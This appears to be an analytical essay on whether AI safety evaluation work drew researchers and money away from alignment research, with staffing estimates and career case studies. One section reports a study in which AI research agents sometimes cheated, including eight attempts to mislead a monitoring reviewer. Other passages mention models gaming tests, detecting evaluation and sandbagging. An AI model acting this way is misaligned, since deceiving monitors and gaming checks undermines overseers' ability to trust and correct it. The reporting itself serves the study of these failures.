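Published papers are a separate way to check whether other research shrank. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) sorted safety papers by topic to study how AI safety research treats harm to Black people. Their sample is 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted for their main programmes from 2020 to 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning in general, three cover language processing, and three cover the ethics and social effects of AI.

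A language model read each paper's title and abstract and sorted it into one of four classes: AI safety, AI ethics, the reliability of narrower systems, or everything else. "Safety" meant research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control. A second model from the same family then rated how central safety was to each safety paper and dropped those that treated it as a side issue. It also gave every paper a main topic from a list of 19, which Silva and Oduro arranged in seven groups. Of the 3,172 candidates, 2,182 remained.

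Silva and Oduro tested the labels by having a model from a different developer relabel samples of the papers. The two sets of labels matched on topic group for 85% of papers, far more than chance would produce. They also matched 85% of the time on whether safety was central enough for a paper to stay in the study, but much of that agreement could be chance, because most papers passed. The study's breakdown of safety papers by topic is therefore more reliable than its exact count of them.

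The total number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Over the same period, interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% of these papers to 32.5%, and agent foundations fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. These falling shares are consistent with the claim that evaluations displaced alignment research, but the number of papers in both areas rose. Multiplying the shares by the totals gives an increase from about 19 papers to about 417 for interpretability and related work, and from about 6 to about 8 for agent foundations.

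| Topic group | Share in 2020 | Papers in 2020 | Share in 2025 | Papers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% | 19 | 32.5% | 417 |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% | 6 | 0.6% | 8 |
| All AI safety | 100% | 34 | 100% | 1,282 |

The number of interpretability papers grew about 22-fold while their share fell by more than a third. The conferences only tripled in size, so interpretability also became a much larger part of machine-learning research as a whole. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) used a narrower category and found 100 papers in 2025 on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside a model. That was a 3.7-fold increase, and no comparable topic shrank to offset it.

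The number of agent foundations papers hardly grew. Silva and Oduro found 37 over the six years, or about six a year, with slightly more at the end than at the beginning. Their share of safety papers fell sharply, mostly because the number of other safety papers grew. There were only 34 safety papers in 2020, so each one accounted for about three percentage points. Agent foundations' share of all accepted papers, already small, also fell by roughly half, because the conferences accepted about three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020.

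Papers on dangerous capability evaluations were not what overtook these subjects. Silva and Oduro put them in a group called threat modelling, elicitation and evaluations, which has 259 papers over the six years. Most of those are about safeguards or testing models for harmful and untrustworthy answers in general. Only 11 are dangerous capability evaluations, fewer than a third of the number on agent foundations. Even if all 11 had been about interpretability instead, interpretability's share of safety papers in 2025 would have been less than one percentage point higher.

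Other kinds of safety research grew quickly. Red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, accounts for 422 papers, and alignment training for 398. The groups that contain these topics, other robustness work, and evaluations rose from a combined 18% of safety papers to 60%. Interpretability's share fell partly because alignment training grew, which is also alignment research that critics of evaluation want more of.

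But the figure of 11 greatly understates how much evaluation people were doing. Silva and Oduro left out preprints, workshops, company reports and the separate conference tracks for data sets and benchmarks, where one would expect to find evaluations. They cite one such preprint, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), by Mary Phuong and 26 coauthors. Many evaluators also write reports for governments or AI companies that never become conference papers. Alignment theorists also tend to publish online, so the count of 37 probably misses much of their work too. Counting conference papers is a reasonable way to tell whether interpretability has grown, but a poor way to tell how researchers divide their time between evaluation and theory.

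A rising count doesn't rule out diversion either. If 30 of the 100 evaluators in McAleese's table would otherwise have worked on interpretability, that field would have had 152 FTEs in 2025 instead of 122. That is a substantial loss, yet its staff lists and publications would have shown only rapid growth. The flat count for agent foundations also has more than one possible explanation. Newcomers who would have made the subject grow may have gone into evaluation instead, or very few people may have been able and willing to do it in the first place. Headcounts can't distinguish these possibilities because they don't show what work people turned down.

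## The scarcity of alignment researchers

The harder a researcher is to replace, the more alignment research loses when that person moves to evaluation. The argument's second premise is that people with both machine-learning skill and concern about AI risk were scarce. But alignment research also needs experienced leaders, mentors, salaries, computing power and access to models, and a shortage of any of these could limit the research before a shortage of researchers does.

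### What could be in short supply

Suppose each research lead, someone who can pick a worthwhile problem and direct others, has time to guide five researchers. For simplicity, suppose also that researchers without a lead produce nothing. With 20 leads and 130 researchers, 100 researchers do useful work and 30 wait for a place. If ten of the working researchers leave for evaluation, ten of those waiting replace them and output doesn't change. If one lead leaves, five researchers lose their guidance and output falls by 5%. With 30 leads, there would be places for 150 researchers, so all 130 would be working. Losing one lead would then leave output unchanged, while losing a researcher would reduce it.

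In real fields, some researchers do well alone, and a good lead can probably supervise a sixth person. But if the shortage of leads is what limits alignment research, a count of everyone who moved to evaluation is a poor measure of the loss. Geoffrey Irving led DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team before he joined UK AISI, and his move could have set alignment research back more than the loss of ten engineers would have, although the institute does some alignment research too.

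When the money for salaries limits how many researchers a group can employ, a departure lets the group hire its next-best candidate. The loss is the difference between the two people's output. If someone who would have produced 2 units a year is replaced by someone who produces 1.5, the field loses half a unit a year, so *a* should be 0.5 in the accounting. A critic who uses the full 2 assumes that nobody fills the position. Similarly, the researchers who stay can use the computing power of the one who left.

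Access to models may also limit alignment work. A commenter on *PSA*, Nguyen and Barnett's post about how few people work on alignment, thought that outside organisations could do less than they used to. The main AI companies share less, and outsiders often can't use the largest models, let alone train them. An evaluator who left METR for a small alignment nonprofit might therefore be unable to run the experiments that would make the move worthwhile.

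The best early evidence that a shortage of researchers limited alignment work concerns OpenAI. The March 2023 essay that counted about 300 alignment researchers also claimed that OpenAI would have loved to hire more of them, but that few great researchers were working on the problem. This was one person's impression of one employer, but it is the right kind of evidence for the premise because OpenAI had money and computing power and, by this account, couldn't find enough great researchers.

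### The dispute over who counts

Nguyen and Barnett published "PSA: Almost nobody is working on alignment" on 12 June 2026. They later changed the claim to "almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment" and called the first version unnecessarily provocative. They said they had written it quickly, after talking to someone who assumed that a large fraction of the safety community was working directly on how to align superintelligent AI. They kept their short list of groups but said they had no strong view on exactly where to draw the line.

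In the reply that counted a few hundred people in direct alignment work, the author agreed that incremental improvements had received much more investment than methods that could scale indefinitely, and thought that machine-learning researchers, policymakers and effective altruists all underrate the scalable methods. One cause is that many people now expect to align slightly superhuman systems first and work out the rest as they go. But the author thought it "a definitional stretch" to say that people who follow this plan aren't working on alignment.

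Another commenter pointed out that Nguyen and Barnett could have used "alignment" to mean either techniques that should work for AI of any capability or techniques good enough for the first superintelligent systems, which might then help align their successors. The second goal could be much easier. The commenter who gave the higher count used a still broader definition that includes work on existing systems.

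| What counts as alignment research | Examples | Rough number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Methods meant to hold at any level of capability | ARC's theory, agent foundations | About a dozen at the theory groups McAleese lists, plus scattered individuals |
| Methods meant for the first superintelligent systems | The above, plus debate and other ways to supervise stronger models | No count |
| Work on aligning current or future systems | The above, plus interpretability, honesty training and the study of misaligned models | A few hundred |

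The first and last rows differ by a factor of 20 or more, enough to explain the whole disagreement about numbers. Nguyen and Barnett's list doesn't follow any one row. It includes some of Google DeepMind's work on debate. A commenter objected that debate clearly won't scale indefinitely and only generates rewards for training. If debate counted, the commenter saw no reason to leave out other practical methods. Someone else asked why ARC's speculative form of interpretability should count when work that builds on current interpretability doesn't.

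Another participant listed reasons to prefer a narrow definition, without fully accepting them. One was that what works on today's models may reveal little about superintelligent ones. Another was that people who set out to align today's models will tend to choose methods that work only because the models are weak. A compromise in the same thread was to call work "meta-alignment" if its purpose is to make later alignment research easier. The person who proposed it would put most of Anthropic's and Redwood Research's work in that category.

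The scarcity premise depends more on why a category is small than on how small it is. The theory groups could be small because few people are able to do theory, because few want to, or because nobody pays for more of it. One commenter thought theory was in a slump because it is hard to see how it applies to large language models. Someone disagreed in a reply, saying that ARC intends to apply its methods to those models and that incremental work naturally looks more exciting as real systems come closer to the ones people worry about. If either explanation is right, researchers' preferences account for at least some of the shortage of theorists, and people who left evaluation would mostly choose incremental work, where a few hundred others already work.

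### Growth, applicants and mentors

A real shortage in 2023 could have eased by 2026 if enough people joined the field. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese fitted an exponential curve to his data from 2010 onwards and found that technical staff grew 21% a year and the number of organisations grew 24% a year. He had earlier estimated about 300 technical full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 2022 and found about 600 in 2025, which implies staff growth of 26% a year. His reconstructed data, which project present staff numbers into the past, show about 400 FTEs in 2022, which implies growth of only about 15% a year. All three staff growth rates are fast for a research field, though none is precise.

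A field of 600 people growing at 21% a year gains about 126 people in the next year. If 25 of the 100 evaluators would otherwise have done alignment research, newcomers would replace that many people in under three months. The loss would matter little if newcomers were as good as the people who left, but fast growth also makes a field less experienced. If nobody ever left, half the people in a field growing at this rate would have joined within the past four years. The number of research leads can't grow as fast as the number of beginners until the beginners have had time to learn.

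The best evidence of how many beginners there are comes from MATS, the training programme that supplied fellows to ARC's evaluations team in 2022. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes its largest programme so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Fellows could join UK AISI as well as Anthropic's Alignment Science team, Redwood Research or ARC, so alignment and evaluation teams still recruit from the same programme. In an announcement for the same summer, MATS said it had helped more than 450 researchers and that 80% of those who finished before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security. Those 450 researchers equal about three-quarters of McAleese's technical count, although some of them work on governance or have left the field.

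MATS rejects many applicants over several stages of selection. On its own, this doesn't show that the field has talent to spare, because the rejected applicants may not be good enough. But MATS also turns away mentors. It accepted everyone who offered to mentor in summer 2022, but only 27% for its winter 2026 programme, so by then a lack of willing mentors was not what kept the programme small. Since it rejects both applicants and mentors, MATS could expand if it had more money or lower standards.

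But mentoring one beginner for twelve weeks is much easier than running a research agenda for years. In its call for applications for winter 2027, MATS, a charity that exists to train talent, described reducing AI risk as one of the world's most "talent-constrained" challenges. Money may be another constraint, since each additional researcher now needs a good deal of it beyond a salary. The summer 2026 MATS programme offered $12,000 of computing power for twelve weeks. For winter 2027, fellows on technical tracks can use up to $16,000 a month, two and a half times their monthly stipend of $6,400.

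Founders are probably harder to replace than most researchers, because their choice of subject determines what jobs exist for other people. Of the MATS alumni who finished before 2025, 10% had co-founded an AI safety startup that was still active. Marius Hobbhahn, a MATS alumnus, runs Apollo Research, and MATS quotes him as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". If Hobbhahn and his co-founders had started an organisation that worked only on interpretability, most of Apollo's jobs would have been in interpretability, regardless of what the people who now hold them would have preferred at the outset.

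Someone who works on building up the field has also written that much of that work now goes into finding policy researchers, operations staff, middle managers, recruiters and communications people. This suggests that, for some organisations, another machine-learning researcher is no longer the most useful hire.

The evidence fits a shortage of experienced leads and founders better than a shortage of people who want to do the research, but it is indirect. No one seems to have counted how many people capable of leading alignment research went into evaluation, and a dozen such people could matter more than the other 88 in McAleese's table.

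### Shortages among evaluators

Evaluators face shortages too, of both time and access to models. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, some testers now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and they soon reach the developer's limit on requests, so they can't run large tests in the time available. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, said these problems arise because AI companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them.

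Money is also tight, because larger tests need more computing power and harder tests need rarer materials. A client asked EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI models, for a harder version of a well-known cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, told Axios that to do this responsibly he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, and that the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them. Each flaw would cost about as much as a MATS fellow's stipend for a year.

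These are shortages of time, access and money rather than staff, although Barnes has had trouble finding top research engineers for METR. If ten testers have already used up the allowance on a shared connection, an eleventh adds little. The next evaluator may therefore contribute much less than the average one. This supports critics who want to move a few people out of evaluation, but it doesn't show that assigning the first ten was a mistake.

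The situation could change if companies or governments opened up access to models. Hobbhahn wants outsiders to test models during training, because he thinks a capable misaligned model could do harm before its developer releases it. Testing throughout training would take more work than a few days of testing at the end. Chan described models that cheat on tests or recognise when someone is testing them. To work out how such a model would behave in ordinary use, evaluators will probably need some of the people who could study misalignment for an alignment group.

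### AI systems that do alignment research

The scarcity premise assumes that alignment research needs human researchers. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment that casts doubt on this for one kind of research. The experiment used Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic language model, to build AI agents that invent and test training methods for reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models.

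| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Fulfils a harmful request that an attacker has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Asserts under pressure something it otherwise treats as false |
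| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

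For each failure, four AI agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the survey and a shared leaderboard, chose a method, wrote a short paper on it, and trained the target model for about half an hour on one specialised chip. Another program scored the result. A monitoring agent had to approve the code before each run, and it rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's behaviour.

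The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If a model gave honest answers 60% of the time and training raised this to 80%, the method had closed half the gap to a perfect score. Each failure had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined them with a geometric mean, which favors methods that improve results on every test. With two tests, a method that closed 90% of the gap on one and 10% on the other would score 30%, compared with 50% under an ordinary average. They also excluded any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

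Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents' methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held when another AI system improvised conversations to provoke the failure.

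For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, and for two and a half years on average. Each had written a paper about at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

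The comparison is unfair to the humans in several ways. They submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, whereas the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts, so it is partly luck. For three of the seven failures, every human idea either scored zero or failed the check on general abilities, problems that a single round of feedback might have fixed. The headline result on deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, compares the agents' best method with the average of six human proposals. According to Anthropic, the agents' method was 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues say that they don't treat this as a direct comparison, and that the strongest alignment researchers might have done better.

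A second test bears more directly on the shortage of research leads. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas, one idea for each run, and another 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so an experienced person's choice of starting point added nothing measurable on these problems. But people had already made the more important choices of what to fix and how to measure it. The agents also relied on earlier human research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique, and when Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a sycophancy run, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%. They tried each condition only once, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

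An agent used about $4 of computing an hour to run the language model, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the cost of training the target models, while one person's eight-hour proposal would cost $1,200. Anthropic sells the model the agents used, but it has released the software for running them, so others can check the results.

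The study has weaknesses that affect how much human work the agent could be expected to replace. The check on general abilities could miss drops of around ten points, and all ten reported methods made the models somewhat worse at following instructions. Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly the agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight cases it tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. No reported result depended on cheating, though a more capable agent might hide it better.

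The agents have also worked on a somewhat more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The best method closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) introduced an earlier project in which agents worked on how to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. Anthropic reported that the agents outperformed human researchers on that problem too.

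All of these tasks are scored. Without a test, the agents have nothing to improve against, and Chen and colleagues expect trouble with failures that are new, rare or visible only after days of work. They don't claim that their results extend to open-ended research that people find hard to judge, such as the work by ARC's theorists on getting a model to reveal what it knows. If automation continues along these lines, the people in short supply will be those who can recognise a failure that nobody has measured yet and design a trustworthy test for it. The long reply to *PSA* had already suggested that better measurement and understanding might be most of what alignment research needs.

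The 2026 results affect the scarcity premise differently depending on when someone chose evaluations over alignment. An engineer who joined an evaluation team in 2023 instead of improving training methods left undone work that no AI agent could have done at the time, and the later results don't change that loss. If an engineer makes the same choice now, agents could probably do part of the alignment work at a small fraction of the salary, so less is lost. A researcher who could make progress on problems without a score is still about as hard to replace.

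## Whether evaluation staff would otherwise have done alignment research

Hiring an evaluator takes a researcher away from alignment only if that person would otherwise have done alignment research. The size of the loss therefore depends on p, the share of evaluators for whom this is true. Nobody seems to have surveyed evaluators about this, so any estimate has to rely on the skills their jobs require, the careers of a few well-known people, and the other jobs evaluators could have taken. On this evidence, p is probably between 10% and 50%, and 25% is a reasonable middle guess.

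### What the two kinds of work require

Much of evaluation is software engineering. In December 2023 METR offered a bounty for difficult tasks to give AI agents, and asked for ideas, detailed specifications and well-tested implementations. Thomas Broadley had worked as a software developer for four and a half years before he joined ARC Evals, METR's predecessor. He said in a talk that he had reproduced most of the team's report on AI agents in a week. He thought many experienced developers could do the same, although he considered one-off tests much easier to build than reproducible ones.

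Evaluators also collect human baselines by having people attempt the same tasks as the models and comparing their scores. Barnes told Filan about a research engineer from Anthropic who scored nothing on one task after spending all the time on an ambitious approach that failed, instead of first earning some points with simple changes. Taken at face value, that result would have ranked a mediocre model above a top engineer. Noticing such problems takes experimental judgement, and Barnes had acquired some of hers in alignment research, where she ran debates between people and saw how badly participants could misunderstand instructions.

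Other evaluation work needs machine-learning researchers. In 2024 Barnes said METR was "very bottlenecked" on them, because it needed people who understood AI research to write and check tasks that test whether a model can do it. Standards have since risen. In a 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, suggested that good tests would probably need tasks that challenge world-class experts and take them days. Evaluation teams hire more specialists to write harder tasks, but this raises p only if the specialists work on machine learning, since a virologist who writes biology tasks would not otherwise have done interpretability research.

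Alignment groups want some of the same people as evaluation teams. Geoffrey Irving, who left UK AISI to start the alignment nonprofit Resolution, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he wanted to hire "very standard ML engineering and research talent" as well as strong mathematicians, computer scientists and physicists. Many of METR's engineers could apply for the engineering jobs, but few for the theory jobs. Irving thinks world-class theorists are, among other things, creative in finding definitions, for example of what it means for an AI system to reason with a limited amount of computing. Resolution said in its founding announcement that people learn, through long experience and intensive mentorship, to judge which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. Evaluators get little practice in this from building evaluation tasks.

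Evaluation work overlaps most with alignment research on training methods. One critic of the field has written that most of what people call alignment research is building training environments loosely associated with good behaviour. In these environments, a model attempts a task and is rewarded for how well it does, so they have the same parts as evaluation tasks. Someone who builds evaluations could probably switch to building these environments within weeks. If this work counts as alignment research, many more evaluators could have done it.

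Whether an engineer would have done alignment research also depends on whether someone would have offered them a job doing it. When Resolution announced itself in 2026, there was still no large organisation devoted mainly to alignment theory. Resolution wants the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, partly because it plans to automate much of its research, which requires a lot of software. An engineer who joined an evaluation team in 2023 therefore probably had fewer alignment jobs to choose from than one who joins now.

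### Where evaluators come from

Evaluators who used to do alignment research are the most likely to have done it otherwise. They are probably a small minority, because evaluation organisations now employ about a hundred people by McAleese's count, and very few people did alignment research when those organisations began hiring.

New entrants with machine-learning training are harder to assess. Many came through programmes such as MATS, which places fellows with both alignment and evaluation teams, so a fellow could have ended up in either field for fairly accidental reasons. Others already had different interests. According to his MATS profile, Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, did a doctorate in Bayesian machine learning and worked on AI forecasting before starting Apollo. If he had not moved into evaluation, he might have stayed in forecasting.

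Software engineers such as Broadley could have helped an alignment group run experiments, but most had well-paid jobs outside AI safety that they could have kept. Almost no specialists in weapons, biology or intelligence would have done alignment research.

Some evaluators' later jobs hint at what they might have done instead. Tom Reed, who interviewed Irving for 80,000 Hours, tested models at UK AISI before their release. He then worked at GovAI, an AI policy think tank, and now hosts the podcast. These later jobs suggest that he would otherwise have worked in policy or communication.

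### Barnes, Christiano and Irving

Barnes is the clearest case of someone who went from alignment research to evaluation. Irving hired her at OpenAI to run experiments on debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge. Proponents of debate hope that the honest debater will win, so that people can check answers they couldn't work out themselves. Barnes used people in place of AI systems, with two debaters arguing about the answer to a physics problem before a judge who had not seen the problem's background material.

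Irving told 80,000 Hours that the team kept finding and fixing flaws in the rules until they reached one they couldn't fix. A dishonest debater could give a long, complicated argument with an error somewhere that neither debater could find. The honest debater could say only that there was probably a mistake, and the dishonest one could reply that a real mistake would be easy to point out. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and Irving says it still has no good solution.

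Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 to work on evaluations at ARC. The nearest thing to a stated reason is her Effective Altruism Forum post describing the new team's goals. She wanted to understand what danger from misaligned AI would look like, find out how far away dangerous AI was, and create measurements that companies could base commitments on. So she saw evaluation partly as a way to help with alignment. Before she left OpenAI, she had also tested its code-writing models for misalignment ahead of their release, according to her METR staff profile.

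Barnes would probably have continued in alignment research if she hadn't started the evaluations team. It is less clear what the field lost. Her team had tried and failed to solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, and other researchers who have continued to work on debate, including Irving, haven't solved it either.

Paul Christiano's move to evaluations was a larger interruption to alignment research. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, then founded ARC to work on theory. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, his job was to design and conduct tests of advanced models, mainly for capabilities that affect national security. ARC's theory group continued without him as its full-time leader, but it was very small.

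Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and reduced his government work to one day a week. He said he thought the safety community undervalued research like ARC's and that very few other options could compete with it. He gave ARC only about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, but thought success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. ARC now expects to grow rapidly. Some of that growth might have come earlier if he had stayed, although donors and researchers also became much more worried about AI in the meantime.

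The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, also appointed Christiano to its board and safety committee in 2026. It said he would recuse himself from all model evaluations in his government role. He has therefore stopped doing evaluations, about two years after he started.

Irving left DeepMind in December 2023 and started at UK AISI in April 2024. In *Reflections on AISI* he recalls seeing the move as setting aside technical safety research to advise on policy. He thought then that most of the safety research he wanted to do was better done inside an AI company, which had more computing power and fuller access to its models. He now calls this "a bad take", because independent groups can do far more than he had realised.

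Irving gave up alignment research when he moved to the institute, but evaluation took up only part of his time there. At first, about 80% of his technical advising was on safety cases, structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use. By the end, about 20% was on alignment and the rest covered most of the institute's research. When he left to start Resolution, he took part of the institute's alignment team with him.

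All three of these people would probably have done more alignment research if evaluation hadn't existed, but their cases don't show that p is close to 100%. People know about their moves because they were already prominent in alignment. When a developer leaves a software company for METR, hardly anyone outside METR notices. The public record also misses some people whom evaluation did draw away from alignment. Someone who finished a degree in 2023 and chose METR over an interpretability group was never an alignment researcher, so their biography wouldn't show the loss.

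### Apollo's interpretability researchers

Apollo Research set up an interpretability team in 2023, and it was still active in January 2025. That month, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reviewed the field's unsolved questions. At least six of its authors worked at Apollo, including Lee Sharkey, one of Apollo's founders. In the same month, Apollo also published attribution-based parameter decomposition, a method for splitting a network into simple components.

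Sharkey later left for Goodfire, an interpretability company. According to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*, his team there works on parameter decomposition, including a newer version, stochastic parameter decomposition. By May 2026 Apollo Research no longer listed interpretability among its main efforts.

Apollo called itself an evaluator, but for about two years it funded Sharkey's interpretability work, which is a form of alignment research. Sharkey continued that work elsewhere, so the field lost little beyond the disruption of a move. Critics could still see the move as evaluation crowding out interpretability within Apollo.

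Apollo's current work partly overlaps with alignment. Its researchers who study scheming ask whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against those preferences will fail. An alignment group might well pay someone to study the same questions.

### The pull of AI companies

If evaluation organisations hadn't hired their staff, AI companies might have. One member of the safety community wrote in 2026 that more than half of the people in AI safety, weighted by talent, work at the companies developing the most advanced models. They were complaining that the field's beliefs about how hard alignment is depend too much on what suits those companies.

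No one has measured this share, but McAleese's table lists 90 full-time equivalents at AI companies and 514 elsewhere. For the companies' staff to outweigh the rest, each would have to count as much as nearly six of the others. If he missed half of the companies' safety staff and the true number is 180, each would have to count as much as about three. That is more plausible, since companies can pay more and offer better access to models, but it is still a large difference.

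Evaluation organisations had about 100 staff by the same count, so even a modest difference in average ability would mean companies employ more of the field's talent than evaluators do. But a researcher who joins a company's alignment team still does alignment research. Companies reduce the supply of alignment researchers only when they hire people for other work, such as making models more capable, running tests, or dealing with urgent problems in current products.

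Irving thinks the last of these is common. Resolution's founders considered joining a company and decided against it, partly because they believe safety research at companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. They also think it is hard to avoid being drawn into urgent work on current systems. If they are right, an evaluator who would otherwise have joined a company might have improved the behaviour of a current chatbot but contributed little to the theory that many critics of evaluation want. Some would have run evaluations for the company instead, which would have added nothing to alignment.

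Company hiring gave people who could do machine learning another well-paid alternative to alignment research, which makes it less likely that evaluation staff would otherwise have done that research. This hiring also weakens the claim that evaluation is the main reason so few people work on alignment theory.

### Moves from evaluation to alignment

Evaluation could in principle have increased the number of alignment researchers. If 25 of 100 evaluators would otherwise have done alignment research, but 30 people had entered AI safety through evaluation and then moved to alignment, alignment would have gained five researchers overall.

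The best-known case of staff moving from an evaluation organisation to an alignment organisation is the founding of Resolution, a nonprofit first called Sequent. In June, *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported that researchers from UK AISI's alignment team had created it with Timaeus, a group working on alignment theory. Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came from UK AISI. Irving had worked on alignment long before he joined the institute, and the other two were already on its alignment team, so none of them is an example of an evaluator who took up alignment because of evaluation work.

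Such people may well exist. An engineer who spends two years watching models cheat on tests has good reason to become interested in why they cheat, and has learned much that an alignment group could use. But there seems to be no public count of these moves, and at least 25 would be needed to offset the loss in the example. It is therefore possible that evaluations brought more researchers into alignment than they drew away, but there is little evidence that they did.

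The loss to alignment research is shorter when people return to it. Christiano and Irving each spent about two years mainly on government work, and neither gave up alignment for good. If transformative AI is decades away, two years out of a long career is a small loss. Both men think superintelligence could arrive much sooner than that, in which case two years might be a substantial part of the time available.

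### Whether the money would have gone to alignment

Evaluation might also have taken money that donors would otherwise have given to alignment groups. The strongest evidence concerns Open Philanthropy, which has long supported AI safety research and could have spent the same money on alignment. In November 2023, it asked for proposals to benchmark AI agents. Its later call, open until April 2025, offered $200,000 to $5 million for projects lasting six months to two years. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year including computing, the largest grant would pay for 20 years of one person's work.

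Open Philanthropy's later call also invited people to propose new organisations, so it could have changed careers as well as budgets. Open Philanthropy was worried that companies and governments were basing promises on capability thresholds while the tests for those thresholds were still immature. Because it wanted to fix that problem, it seems to have deliberately preferred to spend this money on evaluation. Otherwise, some of the money would probably have gone to alignment. Some of the projects it wanted were not purely about capabilities. For example, it asked how researchers could detect a model that deliberately underperforms on a test, which some alignment researchers also study.

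By 2026, a lack of money no longer seems to have held back well-known alignment researchers. Resolution initially hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million. It launched with $160 million, according to Built In Charlotte's *Resolution*, a profile on a jobs site. That is more than twice the $71 million in commitments that METR reported over six months. Resolution says that a shortage of experienced researchers to found organisations is one of the main obstacles to spending money on alignment, and admits that it may worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people. If a donor had moved $10 million from METR to alignment in 2026, it might have taken some time to find a good project to fund.

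Government money was much less likely to go to alignment. The United States hired Christiano to test for threats to national security, and there is little reason to think a standards agency would otherwise have spent his salary on theoretical research on neural networks. Foundational safety research was one of the core functions of Britain's institute, but evaluation came first.

In Britain, evaluation may even have increased spending on alignment. UK AISI's alignment team ran a £30 million fund called the Alignment Project, and the government probably would not have set up such a team without first setting up an institute to test models. Suppose the institute had an average of 50 technical staff over three years, and a quarter of them would otherwise have done alignment research. Alignment would then have lost about 38 person-years of work. If a year of research costs £150,000, the fund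 could pay for 200. That would make up for the loss if about a fifth of the research would not otherwise have been paid for.

Every number in that calculation except the £30 million is an assumption. The fund also can't replace particular people, so a grant to an average researcher in 2026 doesn't make up for a year Irving spent on other work. Still, the calculation shows that headcounts alone could mislead, because an institute can employ many evaluators and still leave alignment research larger than it would have been. METR doesn't run a comparable fund, so this defence applies to UK AISI but not to evaluation in general.

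### A range for p

The table below divides 100 evaluators by background and gives the percentage of each group that would otherwise have done alignment research, in a broad sense that includes interpretability and training methods. All the numbers are guesses.

| Background | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former alignment researchers | 5 people, 60% | 10 people, 70% | 15 people, 90% |
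| New entrants with machine-learning training | 25 people, 20% | 35 people, 40% | 45 people, 70% |
| Software engineers | 40 people, 5% | 35 people, 10% | 30 people, 20% |
| Experts from other fields | 30 people, 0% | 20 people, 0% | 10 people, 0% |
| Would have done alignment research | 10 | about 25 | about 51 |

The low estimate assumes that most evaluators came from ordinary software jobs or from fields such as biology and intelligence work. It also assumes that alignment groups had few openings in 2023 and 2024, so most new entrants would otherwise have gone to AI companies, policy or academia. The estimate fits UK AISI better than METR, because UK AISI recruited from a much wider range of professions.

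The middle estimate is that two in five new entrants would otherwise have gone into alignment. A much smaller fraction seems unlikely, because MATS trained people for both kinds of work and the engineering skills overlap. A much larger one also seems unlikely, because many entrants would probably have gone to companies or policy jobs instead, or never entered AI safety at all.

The high estimate requires a stronger assumption about motivation, namely that most people with machine-learning skills who joined evaluation did so because they were worried about AI, and would have taken almost any technical job that addressed the worry. Alignment groups would also have had to find money and supervisors for them. A value of p far above 50% would require that nearly all new entrants would otherwise have done alignment research, or that far more of the staff came from alignment than the available evidence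 suggests.

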